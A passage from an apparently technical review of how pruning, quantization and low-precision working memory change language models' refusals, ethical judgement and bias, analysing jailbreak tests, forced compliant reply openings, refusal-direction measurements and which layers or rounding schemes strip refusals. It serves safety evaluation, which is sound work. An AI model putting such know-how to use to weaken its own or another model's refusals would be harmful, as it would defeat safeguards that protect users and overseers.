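The *UNICOMP* study seems to contradict this order, because it found that knowledge survives compression best. Von Rad and colleagues compressed Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with two pruning methods (Wanda and SparseGPT), three quantization methods (AWQ, GPTQ and SmoothQuant) and two distillation methods (Minitron and Low-Rank Clone).

The two studies measured knowledge differently. Jin and colleagues asked open questions and accepted only exact matches with the right answer. Von Rad and colleagues used multiple-choice tests, in which a model can score by recognising the right answer or by guessing. Guessing scores 25% on MMLU, which has four options per question. When Wanda removed half of Llama's weights, the MMLU score fell from 61.4% to 40.6%. The model kept 66% of its original score but only 43% of its margin above guessing, which shrank from 36.4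 points to 15.6. With the 2:4 pattern, it scored 27.6%, only 2.6 points above guessing.

Von Rad and colleagues' truthfulness tests, which include questions that the model answers in its own words, gave results closer to Jin and colleagues' findings. On HotpotQA, whose questions each require combining several facts, Llama's score fell from 40% to 18% when Wanda removed half the weights. That test had only 100 questions, but a fall of 22 points is well beyond sampling error. A model may be unable to produce an answer that it can still recognise among four options.

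The choice of calibration set also affects which abilities survive. The worked problems that raised pruned Llama's arithmetic score came from the training portions of two mathematics tests and one science test. Qwen pruned with SparseGPT scored 59.0% on a harder mathematics test when calibrated on the same problems, compared with 43.2% when calibrated on web text. Pruned Llama's MMLU score also rose, from 48.3% to 56.9%, so its reasoning improved without a loss of knowledge. Quantized models didn't benefit in the same way. When Qwen was quantized with AWQ, calibrating on the worked problems left its reasoning roughly unchanged and lowered its score on a commonsense test from about 80% to 55%.

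Von Rad and colleagues did not test how the new calibration set affected refusals or ethics. Their result still weakens the idea that reasoning is inherently fragile, since part of the loss came from pruning with unsuitable text. They add that developers usually judge compression methods by knowledge tests, which may be why knowledge holds up so well.

### Which behaviours follow general ability

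The view predicts that judgement should decline along with general ability and that plain refusal should not. Von Rad and colleagues' reliability tests, drawn from 30 datasets, offer a way to check. There are 17 compressed copies, nine of Llama and eight of Qwen, because they ran each pruning method in two patterns and Minitron comes in two versions. They ranked the copies by average retained ability, ranked them again by each kind of reliability, and compared the rankings with

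ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a copy's two ranks and n is the number of copies. Identical rankings give 1, opposite ones give −1 and unrelated ones give about 0. With 17 copies, a correlation has to exceed roughly 0.49 to stand out from chance.

Correlations with ability were 0.73 to 0.90 for truthfulness, robustness (coping with noisy or unfamiliar input) and ethics, 0.36 for fairness, 0.33 for privacy and −0.04 for safety. This looks like strong support for the view, because ethics and truthfulness fall with ability far more than safety does.

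The safety score, however, averages three behaviours that can move in opposite directions. Only one of them, refusal of misuse, is the plain refusal that the view is about. The same calculation for refusal of misuse alone gives a correlation of 0.83, so plain refusals follow ability about as closely as ethics does. The near-zero figure comes from averaging the three behaviours. Refusal of misuse also had lower retention than ethics in 14 of the 17 copies, though by less than a point in two of those.

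Truthfulness gives the view little support once one sycophancy test is excluded. With that test included, all six quantized copies had a truthfulness retention of 91 to 95, below the 97 to 102 for refusal of misuse. But a quarter of the truthfulness score comes from the test, and the original models score only about 4 on it, so tiny changes have large effects. Llama's fall from 3.7 to 2.8 with AWQ, for example, counts as a loss of 24%. Without the test, the six copies have a truthfulness retention of 96 to 102, much the same as for refusals.

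### The order in two pruned models

Two compressed models show how much the comparison depends on what goes into each score. The first is Llama 3.1 8B, pruned with Wanda in the 2:4 pattern, and the second is Qwen2.5 7B, with half its weights removed by Wanda in no fixed pattern. All figures are retention, and those for the separate parts come from dividing the compressed model's score by the original model's.

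| | Llama 3.1 8B, 2:4 | Qwen2.5 7B, 50% |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety (average)** | 96 | 77 |
| Refusing misuse | 68 | 94 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | 105 | 40 |
| Avoiding over-refusal | 114 | 95 |
| **Ethics (average)** | 72 | 98 |
| Judging conduct | 94 | 100 |
| Choosing between actions | 81 | 99 |
| Awareness | 41 | 95 |
| **Truthfulness** | 56 | 94 |
| **Following instructions** | 44 | 84 |

Llama's averages support the view most strongly. Safety is almost unchanged, while ethics has fallen by more than a quarter, truthfulness by nearly half, and instruction following by more than half. The interval for instruction following is wide, from about 28 to 59, but even its upper end is well below 96.

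The order is different in the component scores. Llama refused 87% of misuse requests before pruning and 60% afterwards, a greater loss than in either test of moral judgement. Most of the fall in the ethics score comes from "awareness", which covers the model's understanding of its own abilities and of other people's perspectives and emotions. The score for emotions fell from 91.5% to 35.5%, which gives the view some support, because fine judgement requires reading a situation. But a model can lose this social understanding while still knowing which acts people condemn.

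Retention also overstates how much ability remains on the judgement tests, because a model that guesses between two verdicts is right about half the time. Llama's score on ETHICS fell from 66.2% to 54.6%, so less than a third of its lead over guessing remained. Its score on Social-Chem-101, the other test of judging conduct, rose slightly. The evidence that this copy lost moral judgement is therefore mixed, but it clearly lost refusals.

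MoralChoice allows a more direct check, since it separates dilemmas with a clear answer from ambiguous ones. If judgement in grey cases were lost first, scores should have fallen more on the ambiguous dilemmas. In all four pruned copies of Llama, they fell slightly less. For example, with SparseGPT at 50%, retention was 91 for the clear dilemmas and 99 for the ambiguous ones. Only the distilled models lost more on the ambiguous dilemmas. This check is rough because the automated classifier that scored refusals also scored these answers, and it may have given more credit for caution than for good reasoning.

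Qwen's averages contradict the view, with safety at 77 and ethics at 98. Nearly all of the safety loss comes from the jailbreak score, which fell from 87% to 35%. That score is doubtful because the classifier often disagreed with humans about jailbreaks, as noted earlier. Also, 13 of the 19 jailbreak scores appear, to the second decimal, among the misuse scores, usually for a different copy, which looks like a transcription error. Refusal of misuse fell only from 91% to 86%, though this was still a bigger loss than in judging conduct or choosing between actions. Without the jailbreak score, Qwen still counts against the view, but by a few points instead of 21.

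### When a broken model scores as safe

Some tests count gibberish as safe, which can also hide a loss of refusals. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests and helps with the other 10, while a compressed copy refuses 60, answers 32 with gibberish and helps with 8. A test that counts only harmful answers would record an improvement, from 10 to 8, even though the copy refuses a third fewer requests.

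Something like this may have happened to the Llama copy pruned in the 2:4 pattern. Its resistance to jailbreaks rose from 87% to 91% while its ability to follow instructions collapsed. Many jailbreaks work by giving the model an unusual instruction, such as to write in a code that replaces letters with symbols, and they fail if the model can't follow it. Von Rad and colleagues suggest the same explanation for an odd result in their fairness tests. The original Llama always stated a preference between social groups when told to, but the pruned copy avoided doing so 44% of the time, probably because it no longer followed the instruction properly.

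Damage can also make a model look less safe than it is. Agnihotri and colleagues gave unsafe requests to the 4-bit copy of Qwen3 1.7B and used another language model to judge the replies. The judge classified 78% of the replies as fulfilling the request, up from 57%, but 42% were highly repetitive. Those shares add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of the replies were both highly repetitive and classified as fulfilling the request. In one example, the model answered a demand for insults by repeating variations on the word "insinuating".

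The objection therefore removes some of the best evidence for the view, but it doesn't show that the opposite is true. A count of harmful answers can't show that refusal survives in a damaged copy, because it doesn't measure whether the copy still writes refusals.

### Ethical judgement in other compressed models

Lin and colleagues tested ethics without the awareness questions and found that some pruned models did lose judgement. Pruning with Wanda in the 2:4 pattern cut the ethics score of Llama 3.1 8B from 81% to 60% and that of a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model from 82% to 73%. Qwen2.5 7B fell only from 84% to 82%. Their pruned Llama lost more than von Rad and colleagues' did on the same three datasets. One possible reason is that they calibrated on Wikipedia text instead of general web text.

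Rounding did much less harm. With GPTQ, the ethics score of Qwen2.5 1.5B was 77.5% at full precision and 77.3% at 3 bits, and the 3-billion-parameter version was just as stable. AWQ at 4 bits lowered the scores of the smallest models, from 66% to 58% for Qwen2.5 0.5B and from 74% to 70% for Llama 3.2 1B. GPTQ raised the Qwen2.5 0.5B score to 69%, so the loss in that model depended on the method. Lin and colleagues did not measure refusals, but Kadadekar did for many of the same models, and found that refusals fell by 61.8 points in an AWQ copy of Llama 3.2 1B. The two studies used different tests and software, but a 4-point drop in that model's ethics score and a 61.8-point drop in its refusals are hard to reconcile with the idea that judgement is lost first.

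Compressed models may keep some of the judgement they appear to lose, but be unable to use it without help. *Decomposed Trust* (Asante, Chowdhury and Li, 2025) studied low-rank factorization, which approximates a large table of weights with two thin ones that hold fewer weights in total. The compressed models read short scenarios and judged whether the conduct was wrong. Their accuracy fell when they had only the question, and partly recovered when the prompt included worked examples. This fits Jin and colleagues' finding that models lose recall before they lose the ability to learn from the prompt. It also suggests that a test without examples overstates how much moral knowledge has gone.

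Refusals can also affect a model's score on a test of ethical judgement. Li, Ning and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Quantized Large Language Models*, found that the ethics score of Llama 2 7B rose when they rounded its weights to 3 bits. At full precision the model lost points by declining to answer some of the questions, and at 3 bits it began to answer them. Rounding the model's working memory instead made it decline more often. Li and colleagues saw this pattern only in small models, while the scores of larger ones fell as the number of bits went down. The small model lost its reluctance to answer but kept the judgement needed to score points, which is the reverse of what the view predicts.

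### Subtle requests and plain ones

The best evidence for the view comes from Agnihotri and colleagues' tests of Qwen3 4B. Two tests measure compliance with requests that the model should decline. SORRY-Bench contains severe and obvious violations, while DeceptionBench contains subtler requests to deceive, some of them deliberately grey. Two more tests measure helpfulness, using explicit instructions from InFoBench and prompts from real WildChat users, who are often vague. In all four tests, the model writes its own answers and the same language model judges them, which avoids the differences in format that make many other comparisons unreliable.

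At 4 bits the subtler test of each pair changed more, and Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that nuanced tasks are more sensitive to quantization.

They report no margins of error and ran each test once, but the number of prompts is enough for an estimate. For two rates p₁ and p₂, each measured on n prompts, the 95% margin for the change is about

1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

Compliance with deceptive requests rose from 42.7% to 53.7% on 300 prompts, with a margin of error of 7.9 points. The last row of the table below comes from their multiple-choice test of ethical judgement.

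| | Original (%) | 4-bit copy (%) | Change | Margin at 300 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complying with deceptive requests | 42.7 | 53.7 | +11.0 | 7.9 |
| Complying with plainly harmful requests | 14.7 | 19.0 | +4.3 | 6.0 |
| Succeeding on vague requests | 66.0 | 57.7 | −8.3 | 7.7 |
| Following explicit instructions | 83.3 | 82.3 | −1.0 | 6.0 |
| Judging conduct correctly | 68.2 | 62.9 | −5.4 | 7.6 |

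The rise in deception is larger than its margin, and the fall on vague requests is just larger than its own. The change in moral judgement is within its margin at 300 items. But that score is an average over the parts of ETHICS, and 68.22% of 300 is not a whole number. If each of the five parts had 300 items, the margin would be 3.4 points and the loss would exceed it. The formula also treats the two sets of answers as independent, but both versions answered the same prompts, so the true margins are probably somewhat smaller.

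A clear loss on the subtle test supports the view only if it is larger than the loss on the plain test. Deceptive compliance rose 6.7 points more than harmful compliance, but the margin of error on that difference is 9.9 points, because it combines the errors of both changes. The gap between vague and explicit instructions is 7.3 points, with a margin of 9.8, so neither gap is distinguishable from zero. Distinguishing a 6.7-point gap from zero would take about 670 prompts per test.

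With 8-bit rounding, Agnihotri and colleagues found that deceptive compliance rose by 4.3 points and harmful compliance fell by 1.3. With AWQ, deceptive compliance rose by 2.7 points and harmful compliance fell by 3.7. The gap between the two changes is about 6 points in all three formats, but this agreement is limited support because every comparison uses the same run of the original model. If that run happened to record slightly too little deception, or slightly too much harmful compliance, the same gap would appear each time.

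The original model complied with 43% of the deceptive requests, so many of them were probably close to the point where a small error would change its answer. It complied with only 15% of the plainly harmful ones. Compliance rose by more percentage points for deceptive requests, so by that measure the subtle behaviour failed first, which fits the argument from margins. Relative to the starting rates, though, the two increases were similar, at 26% for deceptive requests and 30% for harmful ones.

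## The view that there is no general order

On this view, what a compressed copy loses first depends on the model, the compression method and the particular rounding errors that the method makes. So neither refusals nor fine judgement reliably goes first, and two copies of the same model with the same number of bits may lose different things.

The first broad comparisons gave mixed results. *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong, Duan and colleagues, 2024) tested compressed models on eight aspects of trustworthiness, including ethics, fairness and privacy. Quantizing to 4 bits mostly preserved trustworthiness, while quantizing to 3 bits or removing half the weights clearly reduced it. But the aspects did not all change in the same way, and moderate quantization improved some scores for ethics and fairness. *Beyond Perplexity* (Xu, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) found that the effects differed between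 kinds of harm and between compression methods, with pruning doing more damage than quantization.

Later audits haven't converged either. Kaya reports that Kharinaev and colleagues (2025) compared 66 quantized models and found no method that was consistently the safest. *QuantiBias* reports that Marcuzzi and colleagues (2026) ran 13 benchmarks and found that aggressive quantization slightly increased stereotyping but reduced toxicity. Safety and ethics ranked in opposite orders by average score in von Rad and colleagues' two pruned models.

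Conflicting results could mean only that the tests were noisy or measured different things. The case that there is no general order is stronger if there is a reason to expect the order to vary, and margins are one such reason.

### Why thin margins flip first

Suppose that compression adds a random error to the margin of every decision, and that the errors follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s. A decision with margin m flips when its error points the other way and is larger than the margin. The probability is

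P(flip) = Φ(−|m| / s)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. With s = 1, a decision with a margin of 3 flips 0.13% of the time, one with a margin of 1 flips 16% of the time, and one with a margin of 0.5 flips 31% of the time.

*QuantiBias* derives the same formula and relates s to the number of bits. Removing one bit roughly doubles the step between allowed values, and therefore s.

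| Margin | s = 1 | One bit fewer (s = 2) | Two bits fewer (s = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.13% | 6.7% | 23% |
| 1 | 16% | 31% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 40% | 45% |

The wide margin gives almost complete protection at first but loses much of it within two bits. The same two bits make less difference to the thin margin because it never gave much protection.

The formula doesn't take the kind of behaviour into account, so a refusal with a margin of 0.5 is as fragile as an ethical verdict with the same margin. The order of loss in a given model depends on how many decisions of each kind have thin margins, and that may depend on how its developer trained it. The argument that models lose fine judgement before refusal also relies on margins, but it holds only if judgement has the thinner margins in most models.

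*QuantiBias* assumes that refusals of overtly harmful requests have wide margins because developers train models directly to refuse them. Developers rarely train models not to volunteer stereotypes, which would explain why Qwen3.6 27B kept refusing under compression while its writing became more biased. However, *QuantiBias* did not measure the margins, and the rise in bias is uncertain. A judge from the same model family found stereotypes in 4.2% of open-ended answers at 4 bits and 7.8% at about 1 bit. An independent judge found them in 23.8% and 26.6%, with no rise between 2 bits and 1. On another test of biased writing, both judges found an increase between 4 and 2 bits. *QuantiBias* treats the link with compression as provisional.

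There is better evidence that flips occur where margins are small. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) tested the formula on reward models, which score a chat model's replies so that developers can train it to give better ones. In each of 30 combinations of model and quantization method, at least 88.9% of the flipped decisions had margins below 2s. The formula somewhat overestimated the number of flips in these models. It underestimated flips for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model used as a judge, predicting that 23.6% of decisions would flip when 37.6% did.

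*The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) found a similar concentration in two models that answer multiple-choice questions. The original version of one model was less than 70% confident on 16.3% of the questions, and those questions accounted for at least 86% of the flips in every quantized copy. No 4-bit copy changed more than 11 of the 18,125 answers in which the original was at least 90% confident.

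These are correlations, and uncertain answers may differ from confident ones in other ways, for example by coming from harder questions. In *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (2026), Hua and colleagues addressed this by intervening with preference training, which teaches a model to favour one answer of a pair, and found evidence that uncertainty causes the flips.

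Refusals seem to follow the same pattern. *A First-Order Theory of Decision Flips Under Post-Training Quantization* (Razan and Shivam, 2026) examines margins at the first token of a reply. According to Kaya, the refusals that broke had the smallest margins in the original model. Random noise of the same size predicted too few flips, so the simple formula is again better at predicting which refusals break than how many do.

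### Churn and net shift

Churn is the share of prompts whose outcome changes in either direction, and net shift is the change in the overall rate. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) reports that Dutta and colleagues (2024) proposed counting flips alongside accuracy for compressed models because flips in opposite directions can cancel.

Suppose 1,000 borderline requests each have a margin of 0.5 in one direction or the other, and the error has s = 1. If the original model refuses 500 and answers 500, about 154 refusals become answers and about 154 answers become refusals. Churn is 31%, and the refusal rate doesn't change. If the original model refuses 800 and answers 200, about 247 refusals become answers and about 62 answers become refusals. Churn is still 31%, but the refusal rate falls by 18.5 percentage points.

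Random errors can only lower the average for a behaviour that starts near 100%, but they can change many individual answers without moving an average that starts near 50%. Refusals of plainly harmful requests usually start high, unlike borderline ethical verdicts. A comparison of averages could therefore show refusals falling and judgement holding steady even if more judgements than refusals had changed.

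In practice, changes to individual outputs can cancel out in the overall score. In one comparison in *The Vulnerability Window*, a reward model based on Llama 3.2 3B changed 2.68% of its decisions when quantized to 4 bits, but its accuracy fell by only 0.34 points, which was not statistically significant. The effect can be much larger for bias. Hua and colleagues found cases in which up to 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased while the overall score stayed the same.

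Churn also limits how small a net shift a test can detect. Zhuang, Li and Fan, in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, give a conservative bound for a test that puts the same items to both models:

smallest detectable shift ≤ (1.96 + 0.84) × √(churn / number of items)

The two constants correspond to the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. With 10% churn and 300 prompts, the bound is 5.1 points. An 80% chance of detecting a 1-point shift would require about 7,800 prompts. Many published differences between behaviours are too small for their tests to detect reliably, so some of the disagreement about order may be noise.

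### When the errors share a direction

The formula treats the error in each decision as independent of the others. But a compressed copy uses the same rounded weights for every prompt, so its errors may push many decisions the same way. The average rate can then shift even if the original was evenly balanced.

Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026) compared kinds of decision across sixteen language models in *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them*. According to *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), they propose that quantization shrinks margins roughly linearly,

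new margin ≈ c × old margin + b

with c usually below one, and that this line, once fitted, predicts how often decisions flip.

Suppose a positive margin means the model refuses and a negative one means it complies. If c is 0.8 and b is −0.3, a margin of 1 shrinks to 0.5, so the model still refuses. A margin of 0.3 becomes −0.06, so the model now complies. A margin of −0.3 becomes −0.54, so the model still complies. Multiplying by 0.8 doesn't change a margin's sign, so the flips come from the offset b. In this example they all go from refusing to complying, so none cancel out.

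According to Kaya, Wu and colleagues also found that quantization affects some kinds of decision more than others, so there could still be a general order. If each kind of decision had its own c and b, and the same kinds were affected most across models, the type of behaviour would matter as well as the margin.

*Sirius-Tiamat* tested the linear account on a small encoder, a model that picks an answer in a single pass without writing text. As precision fell from 8 bits to 3, the fitted scaling factor c stayed between 0.95 and 1.01, so scaling hardly shrank the margins. But the offset grew from −0.02 to −1.23, and the scatter around the line grew from 0.14 to 2.47. At 3 bits, a margin of 2 becomes 0.67 on average and flips about 39% of the time because of the scatter. Without the offset and the slight shrinkage, it would flip about 21% of the time. The line predicted the flip rate on new items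 to within 1.3 percentage points at every precision.

The encoder's results also depend heavily on the test. Only 4% of the items in its own family of tests had margins below 1, compared with 59% of the items in public tests. This explains much of why the same rounding flipped more decisions on the public tests. A researcher who tested one behaviour on the familiar items and another on the public ones could easily mistake a difference between the tests for an order in which behaviours are lost.

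### Three models and the same kind of rounding

Kaya's November 2026 study gives the strongest evidence that the particular rounding error matters. Its comparison with artificial errors, described earlier, was part of a larger experiment on Qwen2.5 3B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B. Kaya rounded all three models to 4 bits in the same way, and to 8 bits as a control.

There were two main tests. In the forced start, Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to each of 562 harmful requests and checked whether the model continued with harmful content. These openings came from a copy of the model with the refusal direction removed. In the free start, the model received 400 jailbreak prompts and began its own reply. Another language model judged whether each reply complied with the prompt. The table gives the change from the original in percentage points, with positive numbers meaning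 more compliance.

| Test of the 4-bit copy | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced start | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Free start | −2.3 | −10.3 | +3.8 |

Qwen2.5 became easier to lead into a harmful reply (a 6.2-point rise), while Llama's compliance with the jailbreaks fell 10.3 points, from 45.0% to 34.8%. Only these two changes were statistically significant. Qwen3 showed no clear change.

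Llama's 4-bit copy also refused 5.7 points more of the harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it had not become better at recognising harm. It refused plain harmless requests about as often as before. Qwen3's 4-bit copy refused 8.6 points fewer of the harmless jailbreak-style requests, so even over-refusal did not change in the same direction in both models.

The 8-bit control shows that a change in a single reply means little. Running the original twice gave identical text, but most 8-bit replies differed from the original's in wording. In the forced start, the judge's verdict changed on 9.6% of prompts for Qwen2.5, 10.1% for Llama and 3.0% for Qwen3, but the overall rates moved by no more than 1.2 points, which is within the noise. A small error can change an early word, after which the reply may receive either verdict.

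At 4 bits, 18.0% of Qwen2.5's verdicts and 18.5% of Llama's changed, but only Qwen2.5 had a net shift. Of its 101 changed verdicts, 68 went from harmless to harmful and 33 went the other way. Llama had 52 changes in each direction.

Churn also depended on how the reply began. When the models opened their own replies to the same 562 requests, 4-bit rounding changed only 3.4% of verdicts in both Qwen2.5 and Llama. Starting the replies with two compliant tokens raised churn to 13.5% in Qwen2.5 and 18.5% in Llama. The behaviour, the requests and the rounding error were the same throughout. Kaya didn't measure margins here, but a compliant opening presumably narrows the margin of a refusal, so the results fit the margin account.

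The size of the shifts is less certain than their direction. Kaya labelled 800 forced-start replies by hand without seeing which copy had written them. Qwen2.5's shift was 19.4 points by these labels, with an interval from 6 to 33, and 6.2 points by the automated judge's. The length limit cut off many replies just as they began to comply, and the judge tended to count these as harmless.

Small samples also exaggerated some effects. On an earlier set of 200 jailbreak prompts, Qwen3's 4-bit copy complied 10.0 points more often than the original, which looked highly significant. On the 400 new prompts, the difference shrank to 3.8 points and was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. Llama's drop shrank less, from 14.5 points on the first set to 10.3 on the second.

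### Reversing and scaling the rounding error

As described above, shuffled and random errors of the same size as those from 4-bit rounding had an average effect near zero, which suggests that the size of the errors alone does not explain why rounding weakened refusals. Kaya also made a mirrored copy by reversing the sign of every rounding error, so that a weight rounding had raised by 0.01 was instead lowered by 0.01. The mirrored errors are exactly as large as the real ones, so any difference between their effects must depend on direction.

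Other copies had half or twice the real error. The table shows changes in compliance in points and perplexity on the original's own replies to harmless prompts.

| Multiple of the real error | Qwen2.5, forced start | Rise in perplexity | Llama, free start | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (mirrored) | −3.0 | 14% | +3.7 | 6% |
| ½ | +2.7 | 3% | −5.8 | 0.5% |
| 1 | +6.2 | 15% | −10.3 | 4% |
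| 2 | +10.7 | 135% | −17.8 | 25% |

Reversing the rounding error reversed the estimated change in both models, and increasing the error increased the change roughly in proportion. One would expect this pattern if the error happened to push many decisions in one direction. Damage in general wouldn't produce it, because the copy with the reversed error is damaged too.

The changes in the mirrored copies were not statistically significant on their own, though each differed clearly from the change in the real copy. Part of Llama's shift may also come from a tendency of the model itself. Its three shuffled errors changed compliance by −7.3, −1.0 and −6.0 points, an average of about half the real shift, while its three random errors changed it by +6.5, +0.3 and +0.8. Shuffling keeps the same error sizes within each small group of weights, so those sizes may make Llama more likely to refuse whichever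 weights they land on. Kaya estimates that up to a third of Llama's shift does not depend on the sign of the error.

Perplexity, which rises as a model assigns lower probability to ordinary text, was a poor guide to these changes. Applying half of Llama's rounding error raised its perplexity by only 0.5%, which an ordinary quality check would probably miss, but lowered its compliance by 5.8 points. Conversely, rounding Qwen2.5 to another 4-bit format, MXFP4, raised its perplexity by 30% but left its forced-start behaviour essentially unchanged. The two measures can diverge because perplexity adds up changes in the prediction of every token, whereas compliance depends on whether errors change the outcome of a few close decisions.

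The number of bits did not determine the result either. An AWQ copy of Qwen2.5 became 4.8 points more likely to continue harmful replies, much like the copy with plain rounding. A Q4_K_M copy showed no significant shift, although a plainly rounded copy with the same 5.0 bits per weight became 4.1 points more likely to continue them. Churn in the Q4_K_M copy was still 15.8%, so many decisions had flipped, but in no consistent direction.

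In Llama, AWQ and Q4_K_M did not significantly change compliance with jailbreaks, while GPTQ lowered it by 5.2 points and MXFP4 by 16.0. The MXFP4 result complicates the idea that each error acts in its own way. MXFP4 and plain rounding both made Llama markedly less compliant, although their errors were nearly unrelated, scoring 0.07 on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means pointing the same way. Either this is a coincidence or Llama has some tendency to refuse more when damaged, as the shuffled errors also suggest.

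Kaya then looked for the cause inside the models by measuring the projection onto the refusal direction, which is how strongly the pattern of activity linked to refusal is present as a reply begins. In Qwen2.5's forced start, rounding lowered the projection by 0.80 and the mirrored error raised it by 0.13, as expected if a weaker refusal signal made the model comply. But in the free start, where Qwen2.5's behaviour didn't change significantly, rounding lowered the projection more, by 1.42. One random error and MXFP4 also lowered it by more than 0.6 without making the model significantly more compliant.

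Llama fits slightly better. Its real error raised the projection by 0.13, the mirrored error lowered it by the same amount, and across 14 copies a higher projection tended to go with less compliance. But doubling the error lowered the projection and still reduced compliance the most. A weaker or stronger refusal signal can be part of the change in behaviour, but a developer could not use it to predict which copies will misbehave.

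This is strong evidence that 4 bits does not do a fixed amount of damage to refusals. It is weaker evidence against a general order of behaviours, because Kaya tested only compliance and refusal, in three small models. Refusals could rise in some copies and still fall more than ethical judgement when averaged across hundreds of copies. But the results from these three models show that such an average fall would be hard to detect. Across all their forced starts, 138 verdicts became harmful and 112 became harmless, a difference that chance could explain.

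### The same number of bits in the working memory

Xu and colleagues' results show the variation in more model families and at larger sizes when the KV cache, a model's working memory, is stored at lower precision. Llama 3.1 8B refused 93.1% of 520 harmful requests with its cache at full precision, 96.3% at 3 bits and 40.6% at 2 bits. Measured by refusal rate alone, the model seems to become slightly safer at 3 bits and much less safe at 2.

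At 3 bits, Llama stopped refusing about 8 of the 484 requests it had previously refused and started refusing about 25 of the 36 it had previously answered. At 2 bits, it stopped refusing about 281 and started refusing about 8. The net rise in refusals at 3 bits may not mean better judgement, since perplexity had already risen and the automated classifier may have counted some damaged replies as refusals.

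Other models broke at different points. Gemma 2 9B lost 0.8% of its refusals at 3 bits and 91.8% at 2 bits. Qwen2.5 7B was already failing at 6 bits, as described earlier, and even at 8 bits its losses depended on the number format. It lost 0.2% of its refusals with evenly spaced 8-bit values, but 7.1% and 30.3% with two 8-bit floating-point formats used in production software.

The models differed in what they lost first, as well as in their breaking points. Mistral 7B lost refusals before its perplexity rose much, while Llama's perplexity rose first. Different breaking points alone would not rule out a common order, because each model could still lose the same things in the same sequence at its own threshold.

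Xu and colleagues trace the variation to the way each model stores the information behind a refusal. For every earlier token, the memory holds lists of numbers, and each position in a list is a channel. When all the channels in a layer share one rounding step, the channel with the widest range sets it, just as a single large weight can coarsen the rounding of its neighbours. If the channels that matter for refusing have narrow ranges, rounding wipes out their contents. Giving each channel its own step removes a share of the error in those channels equal to

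1 − (average of r² over the refusal channels) / R²

where r is the range of a refusal channel and R the widest range in the layer. If the refusal channels have a range of 1 and the widest has a range of 10, separate steps remove 99% of the error. If the refusal channels have a range of 9, separate steps remove only 19%.

The remedy should therefore differ between models, and in the experiments it did. Xu and colleagues compared keeping the first two layers' memory at 16 bits with giving each group of 64 channels its own rounding step. The table shows the percentage of the original model's refusals that turned into compliance.

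| Model and precision | No protection | First two layers at 16 bits | Separate steps for groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, 4 bits | 90.3 | 1.9 | 88.2 |
| Mistral 7B, 4 bits | 15.2 | 10.4 | 7.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 2 bits | 92.0 | 79.2 | 2.7 |

Protecting two layers almost completely restored Qwen's refusals but did little for Gemma's, while separate steps did the reverse, so the two models had lost their refusals for different reasons. When Xu and colleagues rounded the memory of one layer at a time to 3 bits, rounding Qwen's first layer alone turned 68.8% of refusals into compliance. No single layer in Gemma had an effect above 5.4%, and in Yi 1.5 9B, 33 of the 48 layers each had an effect above 10%.

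These results make a universal threshold for refusals very unlikely. They also suggest that the order among behaviours could vary, because refusal may depend on a vulnerable layer in one model and a well-protected one in another. Xu and colleagues didn't locate honesty or ethical judgement in the same way, so refusal, honesty and ethical judgement could still all depend on a layer as important as Qwen's first and fail together.

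### Whether severe compression restores an order

The margin formula gives little reason to expect differences between behaviours to persist at severe compression, because the probability of a flip approaches 50% as s grows, whatever the margin. The order is therefore easiest to see before compression becomes severe. It would be general only if the margins of these behaviours had a similar order across models.

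One finding suggests that the damage has more in common than Kaya's results imply. In *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared 50 pairs of 3- and 4-bit methods on models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. The average correlation between two methods' errors across passages of web text was 0.82, so a passage that one method handled badly was usually hard for the other too. The full-precision model's internal activity also partly predicted which passages would suffer.

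This is compatible with the mirrored-error result, because two methods can both strongly affect the answers to the same prompts but push them in opposite directions. Within one model, churn might then follow a fairly stable order across methods even though the net shift in refusals does not. However, Chang and colleagues measured errors on ordinary text, so it is an open question whether this holds for harmful requests or ethical dilemmas.

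Severe compression may also cause a different kind of failure. In *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) distinguish gradual loss of signal from collapse of the model's computation, and conclude that repairing a collapse requires rebuilding parts of the model instead of compensating for the error. The margin formula describes gradual loss, in which the model still computes the same comparison between options, but less precisely. After a collapse, the model may no longer compute that comparison.

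When Yi 1.5 9B ran with a 2-bit memory, the share of safe requests it refused rose from 2.0% to 85.2%, yet it complied with 54.9% of the unsafe requests it had previously refused. Its refusals no longer depended much on whether a request was harmful, which made its overall refusal rate misleading. If this were typical, severe compression would destroy the ability to tell harmful requests from safe ones, which both refusal and ethical judgement need, and it would matter less which of the two goes first.

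The number of bits doesn't determine when that point comes. At about 1.1 bits per weight, the Qwen3.6 27B copy in *QuantiBias* kept its refusals and still scored 87.7% on a general knowledge test, down from 95.2%. That copy was built separately as a low-bit model, with the same low precision throughout its main components, so its results are better evidence of what such a model can do than of what would survive ordinary rounding to 1 bit. Gemma 2, by contrast, kept almost all its refusals with a 3-bit memory and lost almost all of them with a 2-bit one. When a model fails that suddenly, whole-bit steps are too coarse to show the order in which it loses behaviours.

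## What a compressed model has lost when it stops refusing

The three views differ on what a fall in refusals means. If safety training adds refusals to a model without changing much else, a compressed copy that stops refusing can still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. If compression reduces the model's abilities in general, the copy may have lost that ability too. A refusal rate can't show which explanation is right, because it measures only how often the model refuses, not how it arrives at its replies.

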